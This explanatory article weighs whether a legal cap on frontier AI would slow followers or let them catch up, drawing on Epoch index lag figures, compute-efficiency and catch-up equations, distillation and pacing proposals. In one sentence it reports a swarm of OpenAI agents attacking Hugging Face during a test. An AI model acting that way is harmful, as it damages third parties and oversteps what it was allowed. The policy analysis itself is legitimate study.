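# Would a cap on the strongest AI models slow cheaper models or help them catch up?

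## What a cap on the strongest models is, and what counts as catching up

A cap on frontier AI limits how capable a model developers may build. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time, and in 2026 a few American companies build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Followers are developers whose best models are weaker and usually cheaper. Supporters of a cap mostly want time to test the strongest models, secure them and learn to control them before stronger ones arrive.

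People disagree about how a cap would affect developers who trail the leaders. Some expect them to catch up while the leaders stand still. Others expect them to slow down too, because they build on the leaders' work, or to lose their place in the market. Still others think a cap achieves little unless it binds everyone. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to people using "cap" for quite different rules and "catching up" for quite different outcomes.

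### Kinds of cap

A capability ceiling forbids any model above a stated level of measured ability. A law could ban every model that scores above 160 on a chosen index, for example. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have written a bill of this kind, which would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ceiling directly targets what worries the lawmakers who write it, but it depends on a good test. Developers can also measure a model only once some version of it exists, so lawmakers have to decide what happens to a model that turns out too strong.

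A training-compute ceiling limits the computation that goes into a single model, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. If a law had set the ceiling at 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 would have been illegal, because it took about 3.5 × 10^26 by the estimates of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5 would have been legal at about 6.6 × 10^25, a figure Epoch labels speculative. Yet GPT-5 is much stronger, scoring 150 on Epoch's capability index against about 139 for Grok 3. This kind of cap is attractive because a regulator can check compute before training ends, but compute tracks ability only loosely. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

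A research-compute limit caps the total computing power a developer uses to build new models, including small experiments and failed runs, but not the computing power it uses to serve customers. For example, a company with 100,000 chips might be allowed to use 20,000 of them for research. This restricts how much the company can experiment to find better methods, whereas a training-compute ceiling allows any number of experiments as long as no single run is too large.

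Release delays and trigger thresholds often come up in the same debate, but neither is a cap. In a release delay, a developer finishes a model and holds it back from the public. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (30 November 2026). The model's ability stays the same during the delay. Outsiders cannot buy it or study its outputs, but the developer may still be able to use it in its own research. A trigger threshold is a level of compute or revenue above which legal duties begin, such as publishing a safety plan. California's SB 53 works this way. A developer above the threshold may build as strong a model as it likes once it has met the duties.

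### Whom a cap binds

Any cap binds the leaders first, because they reach it first. A follower that later reaches the same level must also stop if the cap covers everyone, but can go past it and become the new leader if the cap covers only the current leaders. A leaders-only cap could be a voluntary agreement among a few companies or a national law that doesn't bind foreign developers.

Followers come in three kinds. Smaller firms under the same law as the leaders face the same cap and the same regulator. Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them, and no authority can recall the copies. Rivals in another jurisdiction, such as the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are subject to a different government's laws.

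One company can belong to two of these groups. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models and works under Chinese law. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the American frontier models are closed. OpenAI and Google have also released open-weight models, though these are weaker than their best models. Because the groups overlap, a claim that "open models would catch up" may be a claim about China. A rule on publishing weights would not affect a Chinese model that stays closed.

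### Three meanings of catching up

"Catching up" may refer to how fast the follower's models improve regardless of what the leader does, how far they trail the leader's models, or the price at which customers can buy a given level of ability. A cap can move these three measures in different directions.

Suppose a leader scores 160 points on some index, a follower scores 152, and each gains 14 points a year. These numbers are invented but close to those analysts report. A cap then holds the leader at 160, and the follower, with less to learn from, improves at half its former speed.

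| | Today | In a year, no cap | In a year, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 160 | 174 | 160 |
| Follower | 152 | 166 | 159 |
| Gap in points | 8 | 8 | 1 |

One observer compares the gap of 8 with the gap of 1 and concludes that the cap let the follower catch up, while another compares 166 with 159 and concludes that the cap slowed the follower down. Both are right, because they are measuring different things.

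The right measure depends on the concern. An official concerned with the balance of power between two countries will look at the gap. Someone who fears that a model with dangerous skills will become free to download should look at the follower's own speed, because that determines when the follower reaches the dangerous level. In the example, the follower reaches 159 after twelve months with the cap and after six without it, so the cap delays the follower by six months even though the gap almost disappears.

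A customer may care about neither. Suppose only the leader sells models at level 155 today, and it charges ten dollars for a certain amount of work. A year into the cap, the follower also sells models at that level, perhaps charging two dollars for the same work. For this customer, the cheaper model has caught up because it can now do the work. The price could also fall without any change in anyone's best score if several companies learned to run equally strong models at lower cost.

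### How large the gap is now

The most careful public measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The method comes from the theory of school examinations. Each model has an unknown ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which expresses how sharply scores on it rise with ability. The expected score on the benchmark is then

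1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))),

which equals 50% when ability and difficulty match. A computer fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that they reproduce the observed scores as closely as possible. Two models can thus share a scale even if they never took the same tests, and a point on a hard benchmark counts for more than a point on an easy one.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the overall frontier was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months. The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

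For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch scores it at 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5, so by the central estimates Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. But its score has an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159, and a test that allows for this uncertainty can match it with a later frontier model, which shortens the lag. If Epoch requires an open model's central estimate to be strictly higher than that of the model it catches, the average lag rises from four months to six.

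Epoch thinks its figures may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison leaves those out.

For China, Epoch AI reports a longer lag, averaging seven months since 2023 and ranging from four to fourteen. The fourteen-month lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The analysis covers models through December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.6 has since passed it. The seven-month and four-month figures are consistent because the Chinese average includes the slow early period and uses a stricter matching rule, which treats two models as equal only if their scores are within one point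 of each other.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, with an ECI of 155.5. The estimate uses preliminary benchmark results from just after the model's announcement on 16 July 2026. It is not an official Epoch score, though it fits Epoch's figures for the spring. The size of the lag depends heavily on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the same model was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

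These figures all measure how long ago the frontier was where the follower is today. scaling01 also estimated how long a follower will need to reach the present frontier, which bears more directly on how long a halted leader would stay ahead. The target was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026, at an estimated 161 points. The Chinese trend line reaches that level in March 2027, eleven months after the model appeared, with a plausible range of about nine to fourteen months. This forecast would no longer hold if a cap changed the followers' speed.

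The backward-looking lag is also misleading once a cap is in force. In the example above, the follower starts 8 points behind a frontier that rises by 14 points a year, a lag of about seven months. After a year of the cap, the follower scores 159. The leader passed 159 about one month before the cap began, so the follower's lag has grown to thirteen months even though the gap has shrunk to 1 point. If scores within one point count as equal, as in Epoch's comparison of China and the United States, the lag is zero. While the frontier is frozen, a lag in months mostly counts the months since the freeze, so points are the safer measure.

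A release delay also distorts the comparison, because the index can score only models that outsiders can test. scaling01 suspects that part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up comes from leaders holding back their strongest models. The measured gap can then narrow even if neither side can build anything better than before. scaling01 also points out that an ECI comparison ignores, among other things, a model's size, the computation it needs for an answer and the cost of serving it. The ECI is therefore of little use when catching up is defined by price.

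### From a pause to a speed limit

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This would have been a temporary capability ceiling for everyone, fixed at GPT-4's level. In May of that year OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested a ceiling that would rise over time, with the major developers agreeing to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year. They wanted companies and open-source projects to remain free to build models below a significant capability threshold, so their plan would not have restricted most followers.

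*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, ties the limit to test results. Developers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses some of its work. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too, until safety precautions are in place. Nobody has to choose a numerical limit for the whole industry in advance. But the scheme depends on companies pausing when a competitor's model fails, which is a lot to ask of a company whose own model has passed.

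These proposals had little effect at the time, and some people who now favour slowing down did not support them. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones.

By July 2026 many people inside the leading companies wanted at least the means to slow down. More than 1,200 employees signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for steering the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools exist for slowing down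 together. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories' comments show that they agreed on little else. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

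Amodei's essay followed in September. He gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI systems had begun to speed up work on building their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test that summer. He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training processes. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
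2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the second and third steps could include a cap, and Amodei sets no level for one. He says pacing does not mean halting training. The Indian Express reports that his ideas for an agreement with China range from narrow bans, such as one on AI help with biological weapons, to a shared "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

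On 30 November, Amodei made the speed limit more concrete. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists it as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing in general. According to the Straits Times, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Such a wait is closest to a research-compute limit because it withholds an input to research, in this case the newest model's labour.

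Casar answered the same day that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", Common Dreams reports. If the ban were set at a fixed level, the leaders' models would stay at that level while the followers caught up, whereas under a slowdown the leaders would keep improving, only more slowly. Amodei rejects a halt partly because of the followers abroad. He thinks the size of the American lead over China limits how much American companies can slow down.

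## The case that a cap lets cheaper models catch up

In the American debate, the follower people fear is almost always China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States is "leading China on AI", that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express.

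House Speaker Mike Johnson warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government begins to regulate AI (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he ruled out a moratorium, "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). He also said then that companies should slow down on their own if they want to. That fits poorly with his warning, since China would gain as much from a voluntary slowdown as from a compulsory one. The best defence of the distinction is that a company can end its own slowdown faster than Congress can repeal a law.

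Johnson's two warnings also cover very different rules, and the catch-up argument is much stronger against a cap than against a duty to publish a safety plan. That duty leaves a leading developer free to build whatever it likes, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about safety would change the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

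Amodei makes the narrower claim that American companies can slow down, but only by as much as they lead. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, quotes him as warning that if the democracies slow by more than that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his second essay, partly because authoritarian states might get to powerful AI first.

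Amodei's own numbers leave little room for a slowdown. He puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the second essay. But in the first essay he hoped that slowing down would give safety research "an extra year or two". The current lead would cover at most one year of that. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a larger lead, which he wants to achieve through tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

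Qian asked people in Washington who favour this plan how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any limit on speed. Commentators in China draw a different conclusion from the same statements. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told the state-run Global Times that no company will really slow down and that each wants the others to, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

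### Why leaders normally stay ahead

The politicians assume that a leader that is forced to stop will lose its lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model of how that could happen, although it covers falling training costs in general, not legal caps.

A developer invests i dollars in computing power for training. The price of chips determines how many operations b this money buys:

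b = f_h(i).

The quality of the algorithms then determines what performance p the developer gets out of those operations:

p = f_a(b).

Putting the two together gives performance as a function of investment:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i).

The function f_c, the compute efficiency of the whole process, improves over time because both hardware and algorithms do. From 2006 to 2021, computing power per dollar doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, the computation needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months because of better algorithms.

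When efficiency improves, a fixed level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. A fixed budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

Followers benefit from the access effect while leaders benefit from the performance effect. Suppose a new skill appears once a model reaches a certain level of performance. The biggest spenders get there first. A few years later, mid-sized companies can afford the skill, and eventually individuals can too. By then the biggest spenders have moved on to something better, so the ranking of developers has not changed.

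This version of the model assumes that all developers have constant budgets and the same algorithms. In reality, the leaders have increased their spending and withheld some of their methods. AI companies' investments in compute grew thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the growth came from the largest spenders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. It described GPT-2's design in some detail but published almost nothing about the design of GPT-4, so others could not simply copy its methods.

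Pilz and colleagues conclude, however, that smaller developers catch up if performance has a maximum. For example, computers have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times a student's budget can hardly do better than the student. The performance effect barely helps a leader at the maximum, while the access effect still helps everyone below it.

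A capability ceiling would create such a maximum by law, although only for the developers whom the law covers.

Catching up would also weaken a defence that Pilz and colleagues count on. They suggest that leaders use their stronger models to protect everyone against misuse of weaker ones, for example by finding security holes before attackers do. A leader whose model was no longer stronger could still run more copies, or faster ones, but that may not help much in fields such as biotechnology, where Pilz and colleagues think attack may be far easier than defence.

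### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The model also gives an estimate of the time a follower needs. Suppose a law holds the leader at today's level of capability, and a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and a constant budget. Let g be the factor by which compute efficiency improves each year. After t years, the follower's budget is worth g^t times as much as today. It reaches the leader's level when

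(1/10) × g^t = 1,

which gives

t = ln 10 / ln g.

The follower catches up after about 25 months if efficiency triples every year, or about 15 months if it improves sixfold. Estimates of g differ widely, and these two values are only examples. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need twice as long, because it has to make up a factor of ten twice.

The fall in the price of matching GPT-3 is roughly consistent with the 25 months in the example. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. Astral Codex Ten similarly equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, though that estimate is for a race in which both sides keep improving.

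A constant budget is a cautious assumption. If the follower doubles its spending each year while efficiency triples, its effective resources grow sixfold a year and it catches up after 15 months instead of 25. However, a follower that can't buy the newest chips gets only part of the efficiency gain.

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre projected that if trends at the time continued, the cost of training a model to a given level of capability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. That is a fourfold fall each year. At this rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 20 months to reach the leader's current level. Scharre expected the rising cost of the best models to leave only a handful of companies at the frontier, while the previous best models would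 rapidly become affordable to many others.

He also estimated that developers cut off from better chips by export controls could face a tenfold cost penalty by 2027 if the controls worked perfectly. He still expected them to match the best models from two to three years earlier, as long as new algorithms remained widely available.

Chinese developers have done better than Scharre projected. They have trailed the American frontier by an average of about seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Scharre's projection assumed perfect controls, but Chinese companies have obtained some advanced chips through smuggling and foreign cloud providers. They may also have learned a lot from the leading developers, in which case their past speed is a poor guide to how fast they would progress if the leaders stopped advancing.

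### A ceiling on compute closes the gap more slowly

The cap discussed so far limits what the leader's models can do. A cap on training compute limits only the number of operations in a training run, so the leader can still build better models by improving its algorithms. If everyone shares those improvements, they don't change the follower's position relative to the leader. The follower then gains on the leader only if chips get cheaper or it spends more.

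The following table compares the two ceilings. The leader starts with ten units of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms since the start, and the follower starts with one. Efficiency triples each year, with chips contributing a factor of 1.41 (a doubling every two years) and algorithms the remaining 2.12. The training-compute ceiling equals the training compute of the leader's current run.

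| Years since the cap began | No cap: leader / follower | Capability ceiling: leader / follower | Training-compute ceiling: leader / follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 1 |
| 1 | 30 / 3 | 10 / 3 | 21 / 3 |
| 2 | 90 / 9 | 10 / 9 | 45 / 9 |
| 3 | 270 / 27 | 10 / 27 (or 10 / 10 if the ceiling binds both) | 95 / 27 |

Under a cap on capability, the follower catches up shortly after the end of the second year. Under a cap on training compute, it is still far behind after three years, because it can't catch up until it can afford a training run at the cap, which takes ten times as many operations as it can buy today. If its budget stays constant and the number of operations it can buy per dollar doubles every two years, reaching that point takes about 6.6 years. If it also doubles its spending each year, it takes about 27 months.

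Even then, the two are equal only if their algorithms are equally good. A leader that keeps its best methods secret could stay ahead indefinitely with the same number of operations. The follower also catches up at a much higher level of capability than today's. In the 6.6-year case, better algorithms alone would by then have made a run of the same size about 150 times as effective.

The follower's numbers are identical in all three columns until a ceiling stops it. In this model, a cap never speeds up a follower and narrows the gap only by holding the leader back. A follower outside the law therefore reaches any given level on the same date with or without the cap. The narrower gap is already a problem for Trump and Johnson, who care about the lead. On these assumptions, the cap makes no difference to someone who worries about when a dangerous skill becomes cheap.

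### Small budgets might catch up anyway

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in a working paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, that small developers could catch up even if no law held the leaders back. According to *AI* (2026), a research brief on their work from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, they compared two imaginary developers that both begin by spending $1,000 on training. One keeps its budget at $1,000 forever, and the other increases its investment 3.6-fold every year. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit from the same improvements in chips and algorithms.

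The researchers compared the models by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The bigger spender pulls ahead at first, but after some years its advantage shrinks, even though it is spending far more than its rival by then.

This happens because extra computing power has diminishing returns. In the usual scaling laws, loss falls with effective compute C roughly as

L = L_min + a × C^(−b),

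where L_min is a floor that no amount of compute can break through, and a and b are positive constants. Suppose the small developer's model has come within 0.1 of the floor. The big developer's model can't be below the floor, so it can be at most 0.1 better. Since efficiency keeps improving, the small developer gets ever closer to the floor, and the possible advantage of its rival shrinks towards zero.

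By this reasoning, a cap would only help cheaper models catch up sooner than they would have anyway. But a small difference in loss may matter a great deal. The MIT researchers acknowledge that in competitive games, for example, a slightly stronger player may win most of the time. They are also unsure whether their result holds for models that train on synthetic data or on data chosen during training, because such models could learn skills that go beyond imitating people.

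That last doubt has become more serious because the leading companies now do much of their training after the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the initial stage took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training would rise from about 5% to 55%. As less compute goes into text prediction, a law about it becomes less useful for judging the gap between developers.

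In July 2026, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question with two colleagues. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) finds that the answer depends on how one measures ability. If a measure has a maximum, the scores of models with small budgets always converge with those of models with large budgets. On some measures without a maximum, the leader's advantage grows forever. Many measures with a maximum are closely related to ones on which the lead keeps growing, so the same two models can seem to converge on one measure and diverge on the other.

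For example, suppose one model answers 99% of questions correctly and a better one answers 99.9%. Their scores differ by less than one percentage point, and the gap can't grow much because no model can score above 100%. But the first model makes one mistake every 100 questions on average, while the second makes one every 1,000. A company that wants an AI system to work for days without supervision will care more about how long it can go between mistakes, because a single mistake may ruin the whole job.

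On the Epoch Capabilities Index, too, the score on each benchmark can't exceed 100%, but the ability C that Epoch calculates from the scores has no maximum. Two models can both get nearly everything right on an old benchmark and still be many points apart on the index. The gap on the index has shown no clear tendency to disappear. The average lag of open-weight models was, if anything, slightly longer in early 2026 than in the years before. This doesn't really test the MIT model, however, because the companies that make open-weight models have raised their budgets too.

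Fogelson and colleagues draw the policy lesson that frontier-level ability will probably stay with a few rich developers when a skill has no maximum on the measure that matters, but will spread to many when it has one. They say someone needs to determine whether software engineering, synthetic biology and persuasion have such a maximum.

A capability ceiling sets a maximum for skills that otherwise have none, at least for the developers it binds, so it matters most where a leader could have stayed ahead indefinitely. If small developers were going to catch up anyway, the ceiling only changes when they do. A ceiling on training compute doesn't limit ability in the same way, because algorithms can keep improving under it.

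### Would followers keep their pace?

Each calculation above assumes that g stays the same after the leader stops, which is the weakest part of the argument. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes what it calls a common intuition that China would continue at about its present speed and eventually take the lead. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow the Americans.

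The efficiency gains in the formula depend partly on research at the leading companies. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers often discover better algorithms first because they can hire large teams and attract the best researchers. Others then learn of these discoveries through leaks and from employees who change jobs, or make the same discoveries independently. If a cap also reduced research at the leading companies, followers would have fewer discoveries to adopt. Suppose efficiency then improved at half its former speed, so that a threefold gain took two years instead of one. The follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 50 months to catch up instead of 25.

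Followers could also speed up. The New Indian Express describes a game-theoretic model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard speeds up to take advantage. A government that sees a chance to overtake its rival might buy more chips or invest more in its own companies, which the constant-budget calculation doesn't account for.

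A cap on stronger models doesn't remove the ones the leader already sells. A follower can keep studying these and training on their outputs, so its progress may hold up fairly well until it approaches their level. Beyond that level, it has to find improvements itself. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and especially doubts that China would go on to advance the frontier very far.

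## The case that a cap slows cheaper models because they depend on the strongest ones

In its December 2026 article, ChinaTalk compares Chinese AI companies to a racing cyclist who is drafting, or riding close behind another. The rider in front breaks the wind, so the one behind can keep the same pace with far less effort. If the front rider brakes, the other can pass, but then has to face the wind alone.

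On this view, followers advance quickly partly because they have a leader to follow, so they would slow down if the leader did. If ChinaTalk is right that following the Americans roughly halves China's lag, the United States could slow down and lose less of its lead than many people assume. That would strengthen the case for regulating AI without waiting for an agreement with China.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability in a similar way, into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. They want American companies to slow down even if China refuses a deal, so the number they care about is the gap after a slowdown, not the gap today. Most of the evidence is about China, but the argument applies to any developer that learns from a stronger one, including American makers of open-weight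 models.

### What followers take from leaders

The best-known kind of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of tasks. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of doing this aggressively and maliciously, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 improved because of distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

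Under a cap, developers can still distill cheaper models from the strongest existing model, but they won't get a stronger one to copy. Distillation therefore helps less as a cheaper model approaches the strongest one's level.

The leading labs' own defences could take effect sooner than a cap. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who harvest outputs. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the harvested data by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their users' prompts and the model's answers. Hiding the reasoning also does little to protect programming skills, because when Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action and can train another model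 on the sequence.

Followers also copy methods that a leader has already proven, which lets them skip the failed ideas the leader may have had to try first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some with several times less training compute.

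Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run. So followers would still be working through the leaders' existing discoveries for months after a cap took effect. How many new discoveries followed would depend on the type of cap. A limit on research compute would make them rarer, while a limit on training compute would give the leader more reason to look for efficient methods, which may then leak or appear in papers.

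Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to make other developers try it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek who said the company would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. DeepSeek had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis, but ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet.

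A cap immediately ends this kind of help for any ability above the limit, because nobody may demonstrate it. The loss is probably greatest for new directions such as reasoning models, since a follower hardly needs a demonstration to guess that a larger version of its current model will be better. *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, ChinaTalk's translation of a post by the Chinese blog FuneralAI, points out that Chinese models with scores close to those of Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared only after Fable 5 did. That order alone is weak evidence that they depended on it, because a follower working in complete isolation would also arrive later.

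Training material gets cheaper with time. Leading companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (automatically scored practice tasks, such as repairing a broken program until it passes its tests). Vendors often sell the same material to more buyers months later, at a much lower price. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits a few months and pays a tenth of the price. That company gets the same result from training and can spend the savings on something else.

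After a freeze, this supply of cheap material would last about as long as the delay before resale. Followers would then have to commission harder tasks themselves, at full price, unless the leaders still ordered them. Leaders would have little reason to order them under a capability ceiling, but under a ceiling on training compute they might order more than before, because better data would be one of the few ways left to improve.

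Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, and a cap doesn't prevent that. It might even encourage some to leave for places where no cap applies. Their knowledge would gradually lose value if their old employer stopped advancing. Epoch AI points out that researchers also move to the leading companies. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

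A follower could catch up with the leader almost overnight by stealing the weights of its best model. Under a cap, that model would still exist and would be worth stealing until the follower had built one as good. But the leader would have no more valuable model to steal, and it would have time to improve its security.

Chips are a separate matter from a cap on models, although 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* and others count them as American help. A cap doesn't stop a Chinese company from smuggling chips or renting them abroad, though export controls might. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told reporters that losing all such access could stretch the time between its major releases from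 about six months to more than a year. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If a cap came into force at the same time as these measures, it would be hard to tell how much of any slowdown the cap caused.

### The catch-up equation

Economists studied this kind of dependence long before modern AI. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, asked how quickly new techniques come into use. They took the example of American farmers, among whom the better educated tended to adopt new methods sooner. Let T be the best technology available in theory and A the technology in use. They assumed that A improves faster the further it lies behind T:

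rate of improvement of A = c × (T − A).

The factor c rises with education. For AI companies, it would presumably rise with skilled staff and computing power. If T stops growing, the technology in use keeps approaching T but can never overtake it.

Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, applied the idea to countries that learn from the world's technological leader. They added a term for what each country invents itself. Their equation uses percentage growth. On an index where the leader gains a steady number of points each year, a simple counterpart is

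follower's speed = a + b × gap.

Here a is the speed the follower would have on its own, and b is the extra speed it gets for each point it is behind the leader.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader gains 15 ECI points a year and the follower is 8.75 points behind, or seven months at that rate. The gap is steady, so the follower also gains 15 points a year. Now suppose a law stops the leader from improving but doesn't apply to the follower.

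If the follower doesn't depend on the leader at all, a is 15 and b is zero. The follower keeps improving by 15 points a year, catches up after seven months and then pulls ahead at the same speed.

If half of its progress is its own, a is 7.5. The gap supplies the other 7.5 points, so b is 7.5 / 8.75, or about 0.857 per year. After t years of the freeze, the gap is

17.5 × e^(−0.857t) − 8.75.

The gap reaches zero when e^(−0.857t) equals one half, after about 9.7 months. The follower then has no stronger model to learn from and continues at 7.5 points a year, half its old speed.

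If all of the cheaper model's progress depends on the leader, a is zero and b is about 1.714 per year. The gap then halves roughly every five months but never fully closes. After about 15 months it is one point, which is too small for most customers to notice.

In the middle case, dependence delays the follower's catch-up by less than three months, which does little to help a government that wants to keep a lead through a long freeze. ChinaTalk estimates that the true lead is nine months rather than seven, because leaders keep strong models to themselves before release. If so, the time to catch up rises from 9.7 to about 12.5 months. Dependence has a larger effect after the follower catches up, when it needs twice as long for each further point.

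Suppose a cap halves the leader's speed to 7.5 points a year instead of freezing it. An independent follower catches up after 14 months and moves ahead. A half-dependent follower halves the gap about every ten months but never overtakes, because it needs the leader's help to go faster than 7.5 points a year. A fully dependent one settles about 4.4 points behind, which is again seven months at the new speed. The claim that America could slow down and stay ahead is therefore much more plausible for a moderate slowdown than for a halt.

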